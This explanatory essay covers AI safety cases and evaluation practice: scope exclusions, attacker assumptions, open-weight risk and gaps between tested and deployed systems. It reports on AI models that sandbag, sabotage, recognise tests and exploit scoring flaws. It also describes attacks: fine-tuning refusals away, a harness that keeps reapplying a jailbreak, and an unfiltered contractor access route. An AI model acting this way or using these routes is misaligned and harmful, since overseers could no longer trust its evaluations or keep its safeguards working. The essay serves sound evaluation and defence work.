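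In the example safety case, the top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Evaluators can't test a model on attacks that nobody has invented, so the argument about novel attacks depends on a fast response. The developer would detect a new type of attack within one day, revise its safety case within five and take the model offline within one more, seven days in total. In the example, no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and the inference is that one made with AI wouldn't either.

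People can attack this argument in three ways:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. An attack that went unnoticed for a month would rebut the claim that the developer detects new attacks within a day.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The figures for past damage might come from companies that had reasons to understate their losses.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Past attacks, which people made without AI, might be a poor guide to attacks made with it.

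Barrett and colleagues also raise the doubt that the argument covers only monetary harm. An attack on a hospital could kill patients yet cost far less than $1 billion. The authors could address this silent omission by adding a claim about deaths, or they could narrow the top claim to financial loss, which would turn the omission into an explicit exclusion.

To find defeaters, Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism. The team that wrote the case first looks for weaknesses, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. It also works through a checklist of questions, such as whether a word like "uplift" changes meaning between claims and whether the case covers any threat that nobody else is discussing. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation then challenge the case, followed by outsiders. The team revises the case after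 each round. Outsiders can notice what insiders miss. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

A defeater stays open until the team refutes it, changes the system or the argument to address it, or accepts it as a residual doubt. Until then, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. One open doubt about the emergency shutdown therefore leaves the top claim unsupported.

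Before accepting a residual doubt, someone has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues admit that this is a problem for novel attacks. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks, which also makes it hard to estimate the harm if monitoring fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on recovering from attacks of any kind.

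### Why exclusions can raise confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a number on confidence in the seven-day claim. That claim depends on seven components, including the evidence for each deadline and the assumption that there is no delay between the stages. If all seven must hold and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs a probability $p$ such that:

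$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

The developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of every component, and these components are only a small part of the full case. With less demanding figures, such as 60% for detection within a day, overall confidence fell to about 20%.

Under this arithmetic, excluding a threat can raise the confidence figure. Suppose a case reaches 95% confidence, and its writers then add a claim that no attack would kill anyone, of which they are 90% sure. Their overall confidence drops to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. If they delete the new claim, the figure returns to 95%, although the system is no safer. Barrett and colleagues recognise that more thorough cases tend to score lower for this reason. A confidence figure applies only to the threats the case covers, so the list of exclusions should appear beside it.

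Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The numbers these methods produce are probably more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to release a model.

### Four questions to ask about an exclusion

Three scope statements from 2026 show how exclusions work in practice:

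- METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assesses whether AI agents inside four companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. This leaves out indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, an agent could stay where people put it and skew the safety research they rely on.
- In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic assesses sabotage by the model. It leaves out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.
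- For FUSE, Jin and colleagues exclude tampering with training, attacks through tools or injected instructions, images and other non-text output, long-running autonomous agents, and the harm that actually follows a release.

Anthropic gives no reason in its scope statement for leaving the threat out, and neither do Jin and colleagues. Anthropic does explain that it gave sabotage priority because the harm could be among the worst it worries about and because early work on it would provide experience with later problems. Those are good reasons to include sabotage, but they don't explain why harm led by people is left out. METR's narrower question is at least easier to answer, because a rogue deployment is a definite event, whereas a gradual influence on research might look like ordinary mistakes.

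One report may cover a threat that another excludes. Anthropic's report covers part of what METR left out, because its eight pathways include sabotage of safety research and of government decisions. But it is about Anthropic's model, so readers need other sources for models from Google, Meta or OpenAI. Anthropic's scope statement doesn't name a document that covers harm led by people. Jin and colleagues discuss other benchmarks for agents that use tools, but don't say which of them cover the threats they excluded from their own.

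METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Skewed research, which the evaluation excluded, wouldn't affect that conclusion directly, although over time it could weaken the safeguards that a rogue deployment would have to get past. The exclusion would matter much more to someone who read the conclusion as "these agents can't do lasting harm".

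FUSE profiles each model's dangerous knowledge, its resistance to persuasion, and how usable its harmful answers are. The exclusions don't affect how well this profile describes misuse through text. But testing the excluded threats could reverse a judgement about which model is more dangerous overall, since a model that resists persuasion in conversation might readily obey an instruction hidden in a web page. The scope of the exclusions is also unclear, because Jin and colleagues exclude prompt injection (planting instructions to redirect a model) but elsewhere list it among the tactics their resistance test uses.

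Anthropic's conclusion is the most vulnerable to threats the evaluation does not cover. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", but people can cause a model to commit sabotage.

These evaluations give little indication of what would bring an excluded threat back into scope. Anthropic lists 13 claims that its report depends on and gives examples of events that would call each into doubt, such as a major government relying heavily on an AI system for important decisions. The examples do not include discovering that someone has tampered with training, although a new audit of the model might reveal the effects. METR tentatively planned to repeat its exercise in late 2026, when it could reconsider the scope, but the plan did not specify an event that would require it to do so. FUSE accepts new modules for subjects such as cybersecurity,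 but Jin and colleagues explain that the exclusions belong to the framework itself, so adding a module would not remove them.

An evaluation's scope can change from one report to the next without a trigger. Anthropic's August report brought deliberately created misalignment, part of the excluded threat, back into scope, but it left out innocent mistakes, which the Opus 4.6 report had counted among the possible causes of harm. Readers who follow a series of reports should compare the scope statements as well as the ratings.

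### How exclusions fail

Sometimes nobody assesses a threat because each team has a sensible reason to exclude it from its own document and leave it to another team. At the invoice company, the security team might exclude payments to hijacked supplier accounts because the finance department's audit deals with fraud. The finance department might exclude attacks that involve AI because the agent's developer tests for those. The developer might exclude its customers' email arrangements because the customers' security teams look after them.

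When an evaluation leaves a threat to be covered elsewhere, someone has to follow each reference until it reaches a test. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report contains a good example of such a reference. One pathway covers only rogue deployments that persist, and a footnote assigns those lasting less than a few days to the pathway on targeted sabotage. A reader can then check whether that pathway tests for them.

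An assessment of the tampering threat is harder to find. Jin and colleagues exclude poisoned training data and planted backdoors, and Anthropic's scope statement excludes harm in which people play a central role. Neither scope statement cites another assessment of tampering. The two documents were not written as a set, but someone who chose a model using only these two would have no assessment aimed at tampering.

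An excluded threat can also contribute to one that the evaluation covers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because people had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of such goals, and Opus 4.6 was similar enough to the previous model for that record to be relevant. Anthropic acknowledged that poisoned data or other sabotage of training could change a model's goals even if its abilities and the training methods stayed the same. It had protections against most such forms of sabotage but wrote that it "cannot rule them out definitively".

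A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $S$ be sabotage by the model and $T$ be tampering by a person:

$$P(S) = P(T)\,P(S \mid T) + \bigl(1 - P(T)\bigr)\,P(S \mid \text{no } T)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an untampered model has a 0.1% chance of serious sabotage, a tampered one has a 20% chance, and the chance of tampering is 1%. The overall chance of serious sabotage is then about 0.3%. An evaluation that excluded tampering would miss about two thirds of that risk, even if it estimated the 0.1% perfectly.

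In its discussion of governments, Anthropic considered backdoors that an adversary might plant, and noted that its limited view of government use made realistic testing harder. It had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely. This is the right way to handle such an exclusion, because an evaluation can leave out harm led by people in general but still needs an estimate wherever people could cause the harm being assessed.

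### How narrow a safety case should be

Some safety engineers think AI safety cases exclude far too much. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case in aviation or nuclear power covers a system from the start of development until its retirement. The cases proposed for advanced AI focus mostly on the decision to deploy, and rely on developers having found no serious problem by then. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they pass tests. A case limited to deployment leaves out earlier choices that create some of the dangers, such as what to include in the training data.

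They also object to proposals for a separate case for each stage, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The tampering example makes this a strong objection, because the cause arises in training and the harm appears in use.

Barrett and colleagues also criticize the template they used because it offered only evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Their version supplies an argument, so readers can much more easily find the argument's weak points, such as the inference from past attacks to future ones.

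There is still a good case for narrow evaluations. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) accept in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a narrow focus can produce stronger and more detailed evidence. In FUSE, for example, Jin and colleagues gave 12 commercial models the same chemical and biological tests and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. A study that tried to cover every danger would probably have produced less evidence about chemical and biological misuse.

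Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Aviation's use of broad safety cases is therefore only modest evidence that AI developers should use them too.

Habli and colleagues would keep the narrow studies but fit them into a safety case for the whole system. Their design has separate arguments for ethics, the wider system, AI models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models. It connects these arguments using GSN, so that one argument can cover a threat that another leaves out. The developer of the invoice agent's model could then exclude hijacked supplier accounts from its own tests, as long as the company's argument about the wider system covered them and included evidence that the bank actually phones the suppliers.

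## Assumptions about the attacker

Even when an evaluation covers a threat, the result depends on the attacker the evaluators assumed. A cheap bicycle lock stops a passer-by with bare hands but not a thief with a power saw, so the claim that a bicycle is safe is incomplete without a description of the thief. Similarly, the invoice company's agent might ignore every trick an amateur copies from a website but still be tricked into paying a professional gang.

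### Describing an attacker

An attacker assumption has six main dimensions:

- Skill. A novice can copy a published trick, while an expert can invent one.
- Money and time. A gang that expects to steal $1 million can spend months on the attack and hire specialists.
- Number of attempts. Some attackers get one try before someone notices. Others can fail thousands of times at almost no cost.
- Access. Some attackers can only chat with a model. Others can send it requests automatically through a programming interface, train it further (fine-tuning), or run their own copy of its weights.
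- Knowledge of the defences. A former employee may know which phrases the company's filter looks for.
- Ability to adapt. Some attackers give up when a trick fails. Others work out why it failed and change it.

The number of attempts can matter as much as skill. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one attempt in 1,000 works, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of success, and one who tries 5,000 times has about a 99% chance. Attackers who learn from their failures have a higher chance.

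Security evaluators already score some of these dimensions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compared two scoring methods. The general method gives an attack up to 19 points for the time it takes, 8 for expertise, 11 for inside knowledge of the product and 10 for the difficulty of getting access to it. An attack with more points requires a stronger attacker.

The method for smartcards scores each attack twice, once for finding it and once for using it. This helps because different people can do the two jobs. An expert might spend six months finding a way around a model's safeguards and then post it online, where a novice could copy it in a minute. Evaluators who assume novice attackers should therefore either test the model with experts' techniques or state that they assume the attackers have had no help from experts.

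### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. To understand the certificate, a buyer needed to know its assurance level and protection profile. The assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly evaluators checked the product. The protection profile sets out standard security requirements for a type of product and the conditions under which they apply. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 against the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999).

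The NSA, an American intelligence agency, wrote this profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidents and casual attempts to get around security. It warned that the profile was not meant to protect against determined, hostile and well-funded attackers. It also assumed that administrators were careful and honest, and that any other system the evaluated system communicated with was under the same management. A system connected to the internet doesn't meet the last condition.

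Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, criticized the certificate in an essay that RISKS Digest (2002) republished. He said the NSA's assumptions amounted to advice not to connect Windows 2000 to the internet, run email on it, or install software from anyone you don't completely trust. He argued that a high assurance level doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. For example, a program that reliably paints the screen red is no use, even at EAL4, if you need one that paints it black. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows met "an inadequate set of requirements". He acknowledged that these requirements were the most complete standard profile for operating systems at the time, and that the requirements problem was no better for commercial systems like Linux.

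Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed that the profile was not enough for a computer on the internet, but asked who had ever said it was. He thought buyers should read the security target, the document that sets out the claims made for a particular product. In its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the US certification body NIAP openly stated that it expected people to use the system in "a relatively benign environment". The trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner (2003), in *Windows and Common Criteria*, called the system "securable" rather than secure, and listed parts that the evaluators had left out, including email services and the firewall.

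Jarvis also corrected Shapiro's claim that EAL4 evaluators need not examine the software at all. They have to inspect a sample of the code. According to NIAP, the evaluators of Windows 2000 also ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added tests of their own.

Jarvis was right that the certificate was honest, since buyers can check a declared assumption against their own circumstances, but Shapiro was also right that most buyers could learn little from it about the dangers they faced. The main fault was in the publicity. In an interview on Microsoft's website, a vice president said that Windows 2000 had received the "highest level of security evaluation" of any operating system, across the broadest set of real-world scenarios. Microsoft repeated the assumptions in its guide for administrators, *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, but few people read such a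 guide when choosing an operating system. They would have learned much more from the label "EAL4 against casual attackers" than from "EAL4".

Vague words for attackers cause trouble even in careful documents. The NSA assumed that users would cooperate, while NIAP wrote that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get around the controls. Only the second assumption covers an employee who tries to open a colleague's files. The meaning of such words can also change over time. The NSA described the risk in its profile as "moderate", but in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), Shapiro advised readers to take this as "low", because the term dates from before computers were routinely connected to the internet. A description such as "one person, one week, no inside knowledge" would keep its meaning longer.

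### Rigour and attacker strength are separate scales

The thoroughness of a test does not determine how strong an attacker it assumes. Under the Common Criteria (2022), the assumed attacker has "basic" strength at EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" at EAL4, "moderate" at EAL5 and "high" at EAL6 and EAL7. Going from EAL6 to EAL7 therefore adds rigour, including more mathematical proof, without assuming a stronger attacker.

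A regulator can also set the rigour of the design review separately from the strength of the assumed attacker. For the hardware that protects the keys in digital identity wallets, the European Union calls for EAL4 but adds a vulnerability analysis comparable to the one used at the top two levels. Evaluators then check the design with moderate rigour but attack it as a strong attacker would.

Under the testing method that accompanies the Common Criteria (2022), testers don't have to look for flaws that the assumed attacker couldn't exploit. If they come across one anyway, they must report it as a residual vulnerability, along with the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit it. A buyer who faces stronger attackers can then see at least some of the flaws that the pass doesn't cover.

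The two scales are just as easy to confuse in AI evaluation. Suppose a team sends a model 10,000 harmful requests from a public list and grades every reply twice. This is a rigorous test against people who copy requests from public lists. If one expert who fully knows the model's safeguards attacks it for a week instead, the test is less repeatable but covers a much stronger attacker.

### Who gets help with weapons

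AI developers build assumptions about attackers into their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered two types of attacker. The first was an individual or small group with limited resources who uses a model to obtain a known type of weapon. The second was a moderately resourced attacker, such as a team backed by experts, who obtains a new type of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

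OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology also concerns novices and known threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a model reaches this threshold by giving novices meaningful help they could not otherwise get. For cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A single developer can therefore need different attacker assumptions for different harms.

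Anthropic's two descriptions each pair a type of attacker with a type of weapon, which leaves out some combinations. For example, a team of experts that wants a known weapon fits neither description. Such a team probably needs less help, but that claim requires its own evidence.

When evaluators test a safeguard, a test against a strong attacker usually covers weaker ones too. This isn't true when they measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone. A model that teaches an expert nothing new could still save a novice years of study. Results for novices don't carry over to experts either, because an expert may be able to use advice that a novice couldn't follow.

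States are the hardest attackers to describe because information about what they can do is mostly classified. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably bring out a model's abilities better than amateurs can, but may not match a state. They add that a sophisticated attacker might not bother with a model less capable than its own staff. That would change if the model offered something new or made large-scale attacks cheap. Developers may have reasonably assumed that states had better options than one model, but they need to check that assumption again for the next.

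### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users and fix weaknesses. If it publishes the weights, it loses those controls over other people's copies. Attackers can then make unlimited attempts in private and train the model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier developers of open models for estimating harm from how often the released version refused dangerous requests, since a determined attacker would alter that version first.

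Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of attack on the larger of the two gpt-oss models before the company published the weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for it.

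To play this attacker, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared the results with several open models from other companies and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas.

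The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model.

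The hacking training barely helped. No model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area.

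The study gives much better evidence about open-weight misuse than a count of refusals would, and it describes its attacker specifically enough for critics to dispute. It supports the claim that a skilled attacker with that budget and the methods of 2025 would probably not have raised gpt-oss to High. It gives less support to claims about attackers with larger budgets or later methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training sets were small, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Since OpenAI cannot recall the weights, attackers can work on all three for as long as copies exist.

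The number of attempts an attacker would make depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries while privately searching public code for flaws. On someone else's live system, so many failures would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

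A threshold about novices can reasonably be tested with an attacker who has experts and a seven-figure budget, because the person who alters a model need not be the person who misuses it. Similarly, one person can find an attack on a smartcard and another can use it. People have already published versions of other open models with the refusals trained out. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their altered model gives a rough upper estimate of the help a novice could get.

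### One test, three attackers

Suppose a developer wants its chat model to refuse to write fake invoices. The developer gives ten testers 40 hours each to try to get the model to write one. They use the ordinary chat window and know the published tricks, but not how the safeguards work. All 6,000 of their attempts fail.

| Assumed attacker | Claim the test supports |
|---|---|
| An amateur with a chat account, a few evenings and the published tricks | This person is unlikely to get a fake invoice from the model |
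| A gang with automated access, several months and the ability to learn from failures | Ten people working by hand for 400 hours found no way past the safeguards |
| Anyone with a copy of the weights | None, because this person can train the refusals away |

The result is reassuring about amateur attackers because the testers had more time and at least as much skill. It would need updating when someone publishes a new attack technique.

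Suppose a gang attacking the system is stronger than the testers. The developer can report what the testers found but can't conclude that the gang would fail. If one attempt in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, the testers would have about a 94% chance of seeing no successes in 6,000 attempts, but a gang that made a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. To support a claim about the gang, the developer would have to give the testers automated tools, details of the defences and time to adapt.

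If attackers have the weights, the developer needs a different test. It could train the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how convincing its fake invoices are compared with those that fraudsters can already make. "The model resisted 6,000 attacks" is a poor summary because readers can't tell from it which kind of attacker was tested.

### When the model is the adversary

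In some threat models, such as sabotage, the attacker is the AI model itself. The dimensions used to describe a human attacker are much harder to specify in this case. The model's skill is what the evaluators are trying to measure. Its training data may include published descriptions of the tests and safeguards, and the model may get a very large number of attempts because many copies run at once.

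For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than human attackers could, but that isn't enough when the model acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model may be far better at using its abilities than people are at bringing them out. Evaluators could therefore outdo every human attacker and still underestimate what the model can do. A model that its developer uses internally could also cause harm before anyone runs the tests for its release.

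Evaluators can counter sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on examples of good work, which may bring out a skill that it had been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws. It can't work for an attack that no human has thought of, because nobody has any examples. Evaluators can also set traps in which the model seems to have a chance to do harm unobserved. Harmful behaviour in a trap is important evidence, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test.

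Tests of such models can still be useful. A model that can't plan well or keep up a deception is a weak adversary. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument in February 2026, when it wrote that it did not believe Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. This is an assumption about the attacker, like the NSA's assumption of "non-hostile" users, and Anthropic will have to defend it again for each more capable model. The defence also needs evidence other than tests that the model could fail on purpose. Otherwise it becomes circular, as reviewers said of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

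"We assume the model did not sandbag" is too vague to check. A usable version should identify the model and the tests it applies to, and give the reason for believing it. Perhaps the model had no motive to underperform, couldn't recognise the tests, or couldn't underperform without leaving signs. These reasons need different evidence. Evaluators should also describe how they checked for sandbagging, how large a shortfall the check could have revealed, which abilities it could not reach, and what would make them withdraw the assumption. For the model behind the invoice agent, they might write:

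We assume that version 3 did not deliberately underperform on our 40 fraud tasks, because we tested for hidden skill and found none. We trained a copy on correct solutions to 20 tasks, and its score on the other 20 rose only from six to seven. We gave the same training to a copy that we had taught to hide its skill, and its score rose from six to 16. We had no solutions for types of fraud that nobody has invented, so we make no claim about those. We will withdraw the assumption if we find any mention of failing on purpose in the model's written reasoning.

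This statement needs the second copy because, without it, readers couldn't tell whether the first copy's score barely rose because the model had little hidden skill or because the training was too weak to bring it out. The second copy is still imperfect evidence, since a model that the evaluators taught to hide its skill may be easier to expose than one that learned to do so by itself.

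## Differences between the system tested and the system in use

The invoice company's assumption about sandbagging covers version 3 of its model. If the company installs version 4, or lets the agent send emails as well as payments, it will be running a system that nobody has tested.

### The evaluated configuration

The evaluated configuration is everything about the tested system and the test conditions that could change the result. It has at least six parts:

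- Model version. This includes settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers.
- Safeguards. Some are part of the model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Others sit outside it, such as classifiers, which are programs that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones.
- Tools. A model with a web browser or a payment system can do things that a model limited to text cannot.
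- Surrounding software. This gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and retries steps that fail.
- Users. Employees, customers and strangers ask for different things.
- Access routes. Requests may reach the model through a public chat window, a programming interface or a contractor's website.

Readers can learn little from a model's name about how the system tested differs from the one in use. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. The version can differ too. Mowshowitz noted on thezvi that when Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints (copies saved earlier in training).

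A test result applies to the configuration that was tested, and extending it to another configuration requires an argument about each difference. Suppose the company tested its agent with a payment limit of $10,000 and an employee approving every payment. If it lowers the limit to $5,000, it can argue that the change only makes theft less profitable. If it lets the agent pay invoices under $500 without approval, it has no such argument and must test again, because the employee may have been what stopped the fake invoices.

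### Testing with and without safeguards

When a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. They can test that ability by switching the safeguards off, but doing so doesn't measure how well the safeguards will work when people use the system.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards, which the paper calls mitigations. Tests beforehand show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, and tests afterwards show how well the safeguards work. A weak model can look safe behind poor safeguards, and the developer may then put the same safeguards on a stronger one.

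Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that most developers reported tests of their models with safeguards on or with safeguards off, but not both. OpenAI had published both for its model o1. Anthropic had reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and Google had reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on.

They also compared four models that are now obsolete. They asked each one multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make:

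| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o was the only model that combined high knowledge with high compliance, but it looked no worse than o1 when judged on knowledge alone. Testing only compliance made o1 look no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 could give an attacker far more useful information if its refusals failed.

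Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Their cut-offs for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, were arbitrary, but the case for testing twice doesn't depend on them.

A test without safeguards can also make a released product look more dangerous than it is. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic explained that some outside organisations test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, while its released models generally have classifiers. If one of those testers gets a model to write a working attack, the released version may still block the request.

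### The software around the model

Evaluators call the software, prompts and tools around a model its harness. A better harness helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more buffer overflows. Harnesses matter more now that models work through long tasks on their own. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the harness can determine whether a capability appears in an evaluation. A model may finish a task when the harness tracks its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one.

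A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some harnesses therefore use compaction, which preserves the information the model still needs as the record grows. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.5 performed better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction. Evaluators who left it out would have underestimated the model, and they could not have discovered this from their results.

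The token budget also affects the score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, raised the limit in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance with the harness and budget used, and stating clearly that it is a lower bound.

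Harnesses also affect tests of safeguards. AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it. The harness inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept applying it after the safeguards blocked a request. With the harness, the model produced prohibited material across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers typing by hand would have simulated a weaker attacker.

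A test can overstate a model's ability if it contains shortcuts that real work doesn't. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the task or its scoring, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The right harness depends on the claim. To compare two models, evaluators can use the same harness for both. To estimate what a model could do, they need the strongest credible harness, and to support a claim about ordinary use, they need the harness that customers have. OpenAI asks those evaluating its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, because many users will use the models through it.

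OpenAI wants reports to state the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. The list is good but omits users and access routes, which were the source of a serious gap at Anthropic.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 and disclosed then that it would exempt some users. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed a much larger, unintended exception. Until April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

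About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

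The cause was a label on the platforms' traffic, a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the systems that review suspicious ones.

Testing the classifiers could not have revealed this. Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests that pass through the classifier and $d$ the share of those that it blocks:

$$\text{share of all harmful requests blocked} = c \times d$$

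A classifier test measures $d$, the share of dangerous requests that the classifier stops when testers send them through it. On the contractor platforms, no traffic went through the classifier ($c = 0$), so even a perfect one would have blocked nothing. High average coverage across all traffic would have given little protection, because an attacker who knows about an unprotected route can send every request through it.

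Two simple checks would have exposed the gap. Through every access route, Anthropic could have sent a harmless request that the classifier was built to block, using the same kind of account and flags as that route's users, and confirmed that the system blocked and logged it. It could also have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked, which would have differed by an average of about 400,000 a day. This comparison works even for a route that nobody remembered to list, provided the total comes from the servers that run the models. Searching the logs for dangerous exchanges would not have helped, because the flag kept the unchecked exchanges out of the logs.

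After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations whose content could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

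That is reassuring about the 62, but less reassuring about the red-teaming, which gives a malicious contractor a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. Anthropic had itself identified red-teaming work as a way for such a person to gain access, yet staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. Its February report had not treated the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it now rates the chemical and biological weapons risk its models posed then as low instead of very low. This correction is separate from the rise in its misalignment rating. The correction seems right even if no contractor misused the access, because the February rating relied on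 protection that did not cover a large group of users.

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited another flaw in the platforms to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic has since said it is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

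### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators could copy every part of the system in use and still get different behaviour if the model detects that it is being tested. Published figures for this detection, called evaluation awareness, vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to have treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43% of test conversations, according to Anthropic's system card. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during each conversation, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. Each percentage is the share of conversations that scored 6 or more.

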